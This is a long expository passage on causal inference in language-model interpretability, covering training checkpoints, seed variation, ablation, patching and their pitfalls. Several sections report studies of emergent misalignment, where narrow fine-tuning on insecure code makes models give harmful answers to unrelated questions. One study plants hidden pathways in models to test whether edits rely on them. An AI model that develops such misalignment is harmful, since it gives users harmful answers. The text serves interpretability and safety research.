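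Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can control for differences in difficulty between earlier and later questions. Suppose an older model correctly answers 60% of questions from before both cutoffs and 40% of those from between the cutoffs, while a newer model answers 70% and 58%. The newer model is 10 points ahead on the earlier questions, which both could have trained on, and 18 points ahead on the later ones, which only it could have trained on. The 8-point difference estimates the benefit of exposure. The parallel-trends assumption here is that the newer model's general improvement would have been equally large on both sets, which is doubtful if the later questions are harder.

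### From an experience to a component

The designs so far all measure effects on a model's output. They can show that training on a passage made the model more likely to continue it, or that a success depends on earlier exposure. But an update changes weights throughout the network, so these designs don't show which component stores the result, just as changing "nurse" to "man" doesn't show which attention head carries gender.

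A researcher could study the model's internals more directly by using an activation as the outcome. In the difference-in-differences formula, $Y_c$ would become the projection of the activation at checkpoint $c$ on a fixed direction, measured for both trained and untrained passages. Repeating this for each layer would show the earliest layer at which training on the passage changes the projection. The weakness of this design is that the direction may not keep its meaning as the weights change.

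In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with invented ones. They divided the people into six sets and trained the model on one set after another. After the last stage, they asked the model about the invented names and averaged the activations for each set. The six averages lay along a line in the order of training. A probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not been trained on. Its accuracy was 50%, which is chance, when the model had trained on all six sets mixed together or had not been fine-tuned.

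Checkpoints helped show what the line represents. After each stage, the set just used moved to one end, and sets not yet used stayed near the other. Training on an earlier set again moved it to the recent end, so the line doesn't record first exposure. It doesn't record only recency either, because training three times as long on one set moved that set further along. The problem with a fixed direction also appeared at later checkpoints, where the first set looked the same along this line as sets the model had not yet trained on, although another direction still separated them.

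The order of training therefore leaves a trace in activations, which was clearest in the second half of the layers. This trace doesn't show where the facts are stored, and the model may not ordinarily use it. The model can at least learn to use it, since after further fine-tuning it identified the training stage for new names with about 80% accuracy.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed the weights instead. When an update changes the model's loss on a sequence $x$, they divide the change exactly among groups of parameters:

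$$\Delta\ell(x) = -\sum_{r}\Phi_r(x)\cdot u_r.$$

For group $r$, $u_r$ is the amount that the update subtracts from the parameters, and $\Phi_r(x)$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged along the step. A training sequence's share of the update gives that sequence's contribution. In Pythia, memorised sequences reduced their own loss most through the lower layers.

The researchers then tested this by setting parameters to zero. In Pythia 1B, zeroing no more than 0.02% of the parameters almost eliminated verbatim reproduction of the memorised sequences they studied, and smaller edits did so with little change in the loss on other text. They had simulated each sequence's contribution at saved checkpoints, without tracing its actual occurrences in training. The intervention also corrected the observational ranking, which had put the input embeddings first. Zeroing parameters there damaged predictions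 of other text as fast as it removed memorisation, so the researchers excluded the embeddings and searched the layers above.

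## What can differences between training runs, checkpoints and models show?

The memorisation studies examined how training on particular text changed one model. Researchers can also compare whole models to see whether those with a certain internal structure share a certain behaviour. These comparisons can use three kinds of variation between models, each of which holds different things constant.

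| Comparison | Held constant | Varies |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe, different seeds | Architecture, body of training data, settings | Initial weights, order of the data, and whatever follows from them |
| One run at successive checkpoints | Architecture, seed, data order | Number of updates, learning rate, and everything that develops during training |
| Different models | Only the test inputs and the measurement | Data, size, tokeniser, training method and seed |

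In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and changed only the seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the documents. The software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, so the sequences are also cut differently in each run. A difference between two runs can therefore come from the initial weights or from the data order.

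### A circuit and an ability that appeared together

In the best-known checkpoint study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a text, an induction head attends to that "leys" when "Durs" appears again and makes "leys" more probable as the next token. They suspected that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

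In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't form them, never gained much in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues gave two reasons for caution. They had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so the two changes could more easily have coincided by chance. Something else could also have caused both changes. For example, the model may have learned at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

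The general problem is that many things in a network change steadily as it trains. Suppose a head's attention and a performance score both follow training time and have no other connection. If time explains a share $R_a^2$ of the variance in the first and $R_y^2$ in the second, the squared correlation between them is

$$r^2 = R_a^2\,R_y^2.$$

If each value is 0.9, the head seems to explain 81% of the variance in performance. Saving more checkpoints of the same run doesn't reduce this figure.

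Olsson and colleagues therefore added interventions. In one, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query with a key at each earlier position, and they let each head mix a position's key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and rated the evidence there as correlational.

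Later work suggests that a circuit that explains an ability when it first appears may not explain it in the finished model. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct route from first-layer heads to the output in a two-layer model. At the end of training this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but at earlier checkpoints the same heads had contributed to the predictions. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised the task in their weights.

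### Learning which "lamb" is meant

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) applied the checkpoint design to ambiguous words in Pythia. They measured the distance between the activations at "lamb" in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. At the end of training, the distances in the 14-million-parameter model explained 15% of the variance in the ratings, and those in the 410-million-parameter model explained 52%.

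Across 154 checkpoints of the smaller model, this score jumped around steps 1,000 and 2,000. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 began attending strongly from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. Over training, the attention of certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variance in performance, but the logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85% in the smaller model. By the formula above, a head linked to performance only through the training step would reach 77% if the step explained 91% of the variance in its attention.

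The shared jump is better evidence than the correlation, because a smooth trend would not produce it. But Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the recordings can't show whether attention or performance changed first.

Rivière and Trott repeated the analysis on nine other seeds of the small model. Performance jumped at similar checkpoints in every run, and the largest changes in attention again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. In every run, some head in the middle layers started attending to that word early in training, but a claim that a particular head resolves ambiguity would hold for only one network. The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was a coincidence of one run, but it doesn't remove the shared time trend, because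 all the runs followed the same training schedule.

In further tests, changing "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb" made one of the two heads attend mainly to "of", so it was largely tracking the previous word. The other still attended to "friendly". In the larger model, several heads kept attending to the disambiguating word when its position or part of speech changed.

Finally, they disabled the heads' attention at each checkpoint by setting the relevant weights to zero. In the small model, this lowered the share of variance explained by about 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, a substantial loss given the model's final score of 0.15. One head mattered more early in training and the other later. In the larger model, disabling six heads had an extra effect of only 0.001, averaged over layers, and no detectable effect in the best layer. That model has 16 times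 as many heads, so other heads may serve the same function. The interventions support a causal role for the heads in the small model's main run, but Rivière and Trott did not repeat them on the other seeds.

### When one change comes first

Checkpoints can be more informative when two changes happen at different times. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved checkpoints every few steps during such fine-tuning. By step 8 of 40 in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task, but its answers to other questions were not yet detectably worse than those of a copy trained on secure code.

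Learning most of the task was not enough to produce detectable misalignment, although the two occur together at the end of training. The test used 720 completions per model, so it could have missed a small early effect.

A change can also look sudden because of how it is measured. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that can carry the answer. A set of components passes the test if patching in its activations from another input makes the output follow that input more than 90% of the time. In one small recurrent network, the size fell from four units to three between two checkpoints because the best set of three crossed the 90% threshold. A tiny change in the success rate can cause such a drop.

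### The same recipe, different rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question starts with "Does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A model that moves the first auxiliary would start with "Doesn't". Both rules give the same answer for every question-forming example in the training data.

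The researchers trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures. Every run scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On sentences that distinguish the rules, the runs that settled ended close to either 100% or 0%, while others kept oscillating. The data affected how likely a run was to learn the correct rule, and none of the 50 seeds learned it when the data had no examples in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. With mixed data, the seed could determine whether a run learned the correct rule.

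An average over such runs can be misleading. If half the runs score 100% and half score 0%, the average is 50%, a score that no run got. In an oscillating run, the final score also depends on when training stopped. Qin and colleagues therefore measured each run's stability by the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used this kind of variation to study internals. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could learn to check either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal or that the parentheses are properly nested. The training data contained no strings, such as ")(", that pass the first test but fail the second. All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but they differed in how they classified these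 strings.

The researchers looked for heads whose attention on familiar strings separated positions that violate the nesting rule from those that don't. Models with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. An observer could therefore use recordings made only on familiar input to partly predict how a model would treat unfamiliar input.

### What a shared recipe removes

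Write a run's internal structure $A$ and its behaviour $Y$ as functions of the architecture $c$, the training data $d$ and the seed $s$:

$$A = g(c, d, s), \qquad Y = f(c, d, s).$$

Among runs with the same $c$ and $d$, a systematic association between $A$ and $Y$ can come only from the seed. The researcher doesn't need to list the ways architecture or data might matter, just as a comparison within one document removes the effect of its genre even if nobody recorded the genre.

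This matters for the 270 models because they also differed in depth, number of heads and a setting called weight decay. None of the 90 one-layer models had the relevant heads, and none learned the nesting rule. Suppose that half of the 180 deeper models had such a head and half followed the rule, with no connection between the two. Then 50% of the models with a head would follow the rule. Of the 180 models without one, only 45 would, all of them deeper models, which is 25%. Pooling all depths would therefore produce a 25-point difference that came entirely from including the one-layer models.

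Li and colleagues found the association both among two-layer models and among three-layer models, so depth doesn't explain it. Attention patterns also improved predictions over those made from the settings alone.

The seed is still a poor instrument for a particular head, because it affects every component. A run that develops the head may also develop something else that implements the rule. Li and colleagues tested for this by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models where a head consistently attended to violations, but rose in models with a more common type of head, whose attention target depends on whether the last parenthesis violates the rule. Models with this more common type were more likely to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made them follow it less well.

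So the correlation across seeds supports a prediction about the next run of the same recipe, but it doesn't even show the direction of a head's effect. Li and colleagues argue that such predictions are still valuable because they could help a developer anticipate failures on untested inputs.

### What ten runs can establish

Most researchers have far fewer than 270 models. If a structural measure and a behaviour have a correlation of $r$ across $n$ independent runs, an approximate 95% interval comes from

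$$\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

converted back with the hyperbolic tangent. The table gives this interval for an observed correlation of 0.5. It also gives the chance that a study would find a significant result at the 5% level if the true correlation were 0.5.

| Runs | 95% interval | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.25 to 0.87 | 27% |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 31% |
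| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 96% |

With ten runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so any study that detects a true correlation of 0.5 will overstate it. Searching all 384 heads of the 410-million-parameter Pythia would add false positives. Head 2 of layer 3 in one run also doesn't correspond to any particular head in another, so a researcher has to compare heads by what they do, for instance by taking the highest attention to the disambiguating word among all heads in each run.

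Ten runs are enough to detect a very strong relationship. If five runs follow one rule and five the other, and a head appears in exactly the first five, the probability of a split this clean in either direction by chance is 2/252, or about 0.008. A few runs can also show that a feature of training is common, or that a claim holds for only one network. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *Embryology of a Language Model* that four seeds of a three-million-parameter model developed a similar overall organisation. Their measure uses small perturbations of the weights, so it isn't purely observational.

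Models trained with different seeds can behave similarly but use different mechanisms. In a study by He and colleagues, ten Pythia runs that differed only in seed scored 91% to 99% on the same task. A single attention head could supply the answer in some runs, while others needed two heads or at least three. Behaviour can also differ more than average scores suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers in accuracy among their 50 runs, but on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

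### Comparing different models

Pythia models of all sizes use the same data and tokeniser, so a comparison across sizes holds both constant. Comparisons between families do not, because a developer who builds a larger model usually also uses newer data, a different tokeniser and a revised post-training method. Any of these changes could explain a feature that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks.

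Schreiber and Goldstein's results on emergent misalignment illustrate the difficulty. Across 13 models from several families, larger models showed more emergent misalignment (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). The formula above gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.89, and even that interval treats models from the same family as independent. Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect on both seeds. They had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, but both were also mixtures of experts. An earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters found a nonsignificant correlation in the opposite direction. The sign of a scaling result can also depend on the prompts, as it did across Noël's 36 framings.

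They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two. This removes differences between models that come from their original tendencies or from the general damage of fine-tuning on code, but it can't explain why the remaining effect differs between models. Three more of the open models showed the effect with only one of two seeds, so researchers using one seed per model could have mistaken a difference between seeds for a difference between models.

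### One input, two related models

The comparison of OLMo-2 and Pythia on sentences from novels subtracted out the difficulty of the text, but the two model families differed in many ways besides their exposure to those sentences. The subtraction works better when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because the two share an architecture, a tokeniser and all training before the fine-tuning.

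*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares a base model with three copies, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. For a prompt $x$ with a misaligned answer $y^-$ and an aligned answer $y^+$, the quantity of interest is essentially

$$\Delta S = \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^+\mid x)}.$$

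An answer that is improbable only because it is long or oddly worded tends to be improbable for both models, so this effect cancels when they are compared. On ten validation pairs, the average shift was between 0.290 and 0.296 for all three copies, and in each copy nine of the ten pairs shifted towards the misaligned answer. The medical model's shift is less surprising than the other two because that model had written the answers. The similar shifts show a shared change in preference, but different circuits could produce it.

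Activations can be subtracted in the same way, because a lightly fine-tuned copy starts from the base model's weights and its coordinates probably keep much of their meaning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and finds that the shifts on training prompts overlap moderately to strongly with those on unrelated evaluation prompts.

The same paper reports that a model's activations on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. The later misalignment can't have caused those activations. But the activations also encode the topic and wording of each prompt, and some topics may give a misaligned model more opportunities to say something harmful.

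### Should a science of AI study training?

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers must study how training produces a model's behaviour, rather than treat the model as a finished object and correct its faults afterwards. An explanation of why a model gave a certain answer applies to one set of weights, whereas an explanation of why training produces that behaviour could apply to models that don't exist yet. They propose to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property.

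Researchers comparing training runs also have to decide which differences count as noise. Averaging over seeds assumes that the details of individual runs don't matter. That is sensible for a claim about how models of a certain kind learn grammar, but not for an audit of one deployed model, which may be the run that learned an unusual rule. If a function's location varies between seeds, a general theory shouldn't specify where it is.

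Repeated training runs are expensive, especially for large models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they had limited computing power. The compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so ten runs of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia would take about 29 times as much as ten runs at 410 million. For the largest commercial models, even a second run is hard to justify for research alone, and the table above suggests that detecting a moderate correlation reliably takes about thirty runs.

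Small models are only a partial solution, because thirty small training runs could give a precise result that doesn't apply to the models people use. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the phases of learning were similar at all five model sizes they studied. But the attention heads that mattered in Rivière and Trott's smallest model had barely detectable counterparts in a larger one, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with an estimated 200 billion parameters or more.

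Some of these comparisons require fewer resources than a full training run. Saving more checkpoints mainly requires storage, and would have shown what happened between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in Pythia. Repeating only the fine-tuning is feasible even for large models. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds for a model with 671 billion parameters, with about 40 update steps per run. Such repeats can show how much the results of fine-tuning vary by chance, but every copy inherits the chance effects of the single seed used in pretraining.

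## What are the weaknesses of ablation and patching?

Several of the observational results described so far looked different once researchers edited the model. In the small networks trained on parentheses, for example, a type of attention head was correlated with the nesting rule, but researchers found by editing the networks that it worked against the rule, which they could not have learned from recordings alone.

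An edit can show whether an activation affects the output because the researcher sets the activation's value, so nothing earlier in the network determines it. No upstream confounder can then explain a change in the output. In the legal-and-chat example, genre raised both the feature and the rate of hedging. Switching the feature off in the legal documents doesn't change their genre, and the model still hedges in 60% of them.

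An ablation or patching experiment measures the effect of one particular edit. Treating that effect as evidence about the unedited model requires further assumptions, which can be wrong.

### Activations that the model never produces

Ablation or patching may put a network into a state that no input would. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason. Suppose that a model's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, and that two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about 41% farther from the origin than the edge of the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes guarantees that a patched activation stays inside.

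They also measured the problem in Llama-based models for three common methods: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses training to find directions along which patching produces the expected answer. With all three methods, edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other.

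If $v$ is the unnatural part of the edit and $f(h+v) = f(h)$, the edit is harmless for a claim about the output, but it may still mislead someone studying a neuron between the edit and the output.

Their example of a misleading edit is a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Class A produces the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B produces $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The network outputs A if any of three ReLU neurons is active. One of them computes $\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is zero for all four activations. The difference in means between the classes is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, and adding it to the first B activation gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$. That neuron now has a value of 0.5 while the other two are zero, so the network outputs A. This output comes from a neuron that plays no part in classifying unedited inputs, even though the edit seems to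 confirm that the network reads the class from this direction. On the second B activation, the same edit produces A through a neuron that class A inputs do activate.

In a real network, nobody knows which successful edits work through such hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each planted unit's threshold above the highest input it received on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways stayed inactive on those prompts. They could then test whether an edit had relied on the pathways by switching them off afterward. The study covered 1,405,500 edits.

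Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones failed to identify misleading edits on a task about "he" and "she". Two such measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for picking out the successful edits that relied on a planted pathway, which is worse than guessing. These edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit could trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often took a larger one.

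Their alternative restricts each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, partly because the test is designed to remove exactly that activity. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounts for combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

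In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was a restricted form of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B depended on out-of-range neurons. These figures provide little evidence about unusual combinations, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of those that Liu and Chen planted.

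Distributed alignment search (DAS) deserves particular suspicion because it searches for any direction that produces the expected answer. When DAS was trained on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways.

### An edit that stayed close to natural activations

Some edits leave a model close to its usual states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which made the rating collapse, and then restored the original activation at one position. Restoring it at the line break after the answer recovered 24.3% of the confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%).

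At both positions, the activations before and after restoration had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which is typical of two ordinary prompts. The strongest steering edits in the main experiments moved activations slightly further than the paper acknowledges, with cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.995, whereas 95% of natural pairs were above about 0.997. But steering moved activations at the control position just as far without affecting confidence, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. Since distance did so poorly in Liu and Chen's tests, the contrast between the two positions is better evidence than the cosine similarities.

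### Two pathways to the same behaviour

Editing a component can also leave the output unchanged even though the component contributes to it. Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has several causes that would each have been enough. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down after both a grease fire and a lightning strike, and would still have burned down if only one of them had been prevented.

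The table shows a behaviour $Y$ (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) that depends on two pathways.

| Pathway A | Pathway B | $Y$ if either is enough | $Y$ if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

If pathways A and B can each produce a behaviour on their own, ablating only one changes nothing, but ablating both removes the behaviour. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 when a pathway is on and 0 when it is off, the behaviour is $Y = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$. A researcher who ablates one pathway at a time can't distinguish this case from $Y = 1$, where the behaviour depends on neither pathway.

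Starting with both pathways off gives a different picture. Restoring A alone brings the behaviour back if either pathway is enough, but does nothing if both are needed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction:

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,1) = \big[Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)\big] + I, \qquad I = Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0).$$

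The first argument of $Y$ is the component and the second is the rest of the model. In the table, $I$ is −1 if either pathway alone is enough and +1 if both are needed.

In a language model, the interaction tends to be larger when the two prompts used for patching differ more. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking attention heads by removal and by restoration gave almost the same order (correlation 0.996), but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 with less similar prompts. Closely matched pairs therefore help with patching as well as with observation.

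### Backups and counterweights

GPT-2 small shows a well-known case of redundancy when it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally favours the right name by 2.57 logits and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

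When a component is ablated, other components can compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual heads in later layers, though the repair was incomplete.

Recording activations may not reveal a dormant backup, because it can have the same activations as an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues instead ablate the known heads first, then look for components whose ablation now has a larger effect. This identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examines only the intact model. However, the researcher must already know which heads to ablate first.

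Redundancy can also come from the text. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning, Kumaran and colleagues restored confidence by patching the activation at the line break after the answer. But replacing that activation with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the control position, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information.

But models don't always have backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had identified for the concept of animacy in four models, then searched again. It found almost nothing that could replace them, though it could have missed a backup spread over many components.

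Some apparent repair may involve no backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute it to counterweights, which are components that already oppose another component in the intact model. If one component adds 4 logits and a second responds by subtracting 1, their total is 3. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the output falls by 3 instead of 4. The second component has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there, but it appears to have repaired a quarter of the damage.

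To test this, the researchers varied the signal of one or two central neurons in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. They had chosen the directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsity, so the share may differ elsewhere.

Ablating components together can also hide their effects. If one component raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged even though each one affects it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore tests many partial ablations, some random and some chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible.

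### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers often ablate a component by replacing its value with zero, an average, or a resampled value (the one it had on another prompt). These choices can give contradictory results.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their averages, or with their values from other capital questions, hardly changed the answer.

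The explanation is that these neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. Their typical size was 2.53 and their typical deviation from the average only 0.12. Writing an activation as

$$a_i = \bar a + (a_i - \bar a)$$

separates the constant part from the part that depends on the question. Zeroing removes both, whereas an average removes only the second. The model needed the constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other capital.

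Ahmad and colleagues place all replacement values on one scale. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v-a-a'}{a-a'}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on true and false statements, and −1 gives it the activation it has on the other statement. The table shows this for a neuron whose activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones.

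| Replacement | Value | Dose on true statements | Dose on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching statement's value | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing this neuron doesn't remove its signal. It pushes the model towards "false" on every statement, further than a real false statement would.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

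Suppose the margin in favour of the correct verdict rises by one logit per unit of dose. Zeroing the activation then lowers the margin by 3 on true statements and raises it by 1 on false ones, which averages to a fall of 1 if there are equal numbers of each. Replacing the activation with its average lowers the margin by 1 on every statement. A researcher who reports only the mean effect would see no difference between the two edits.

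*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two cases from practice. In one, a feature seemed important for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. In the other, steering smoothly raised the average probability of the desired answer but lowered it for a substantial share of the examples.

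This weakness is easier to fix than the others. A researcher can run each prompt with and without the edit and plot the effect on each one, which would reveal the reversals. If the researcher picks subgroups after looking at the results, they need to test those subgroups on new prompts.

### From one edit to a general claim

An edit may consistently affect the tested prompts and still support only a narrow claim. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as one where the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before answering "Scar". Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the first step alone made three models prefer "Simba", or the corresponding intermediate answer, in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never had this effect.

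These 12 neurons can't simply be called the neurons for Simba, because in 17 of the 28 cases two non-overlapping subsets of them were each enough to change the preference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such overdetermination is the main problem for causal methods because it allows several incompatible explanations of one behaviour.

Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically reduced the preference for the right answer by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from transferring "Simba". The same neurons still had an effect when Yavuz rephrased the question, but their effect on other questions was much weaker.

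A component's effect in an otherwise normal run may change when another component is altered, and patching one head at a time can't test this. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) altered an upstream head in GPT-2 small and measured the effect of a later name-copying head again. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The single-head measurement therefore held up well for this connection, though they treat the result as exploratory.

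### Threats to recordings and to edits

Intervention removes the upstream confounding that can affect observational results, but it can put the network into states that it never really enters, which observation avoids. The other threats affect both methods, in different ways.

| Threat | Observational designs | Ablation, patching and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Genre, position or an unrecorded cause can produce the whole correlation. | The researcher sets the activation, so no upstream cause can explain the change in output. |
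| Unnatural states | Absent with ordinary text, though constructed prompts may be unusual. | The edit may trigger a pathway that natural inputs leave silent, and a small distance from natural activations does not rule this out. |
| Redundancy | Pathways that are always active together are inseparable, and a dormant backup can look irrelevant. | Ablating one pathway may change nothing. Ablating combinations or restoring one pathway can expose the others. |
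| Choice of baseline | The result depends on the comparison passages, matched texts or framings. | The result depends on the replacement value and on whether the researcher removes or restores the component. |
| Generalisation | The result may not hold for kinds of text outside the sample. | The result may not hold for other prompts or edit strengths, or when other components change. |
| Wrong variable | The feature may track format or length instead of the property of interest. | The edit may remove a constant signal or cause general disruption instead of changing the property of interest. |

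## How often do observational findings survive an intervention?

Ablation and patching are still the usual check on a causal claim that comes from recordings, though they can mislead. Social scientists have run checks of this kind for much longer. In a within-study comparison, they take a randomised experiment, replace its control group with people from another source, and see how close observational methods come to the experimental result.

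### Job training without the control group

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration in the United States gave 9- to 18-month jobs to people with poor prospects, such as former offenders and long-term welfare recipients. Administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, calculated that the programme raised men's later annual earnings by $886 and women's by $851. He then compared the trainees with people from two national surveys instead of the control groups. The table shows some of his estimates for men.

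| Comparison group | Plain difference in later earnings | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for all recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| Panel survey, household heads | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
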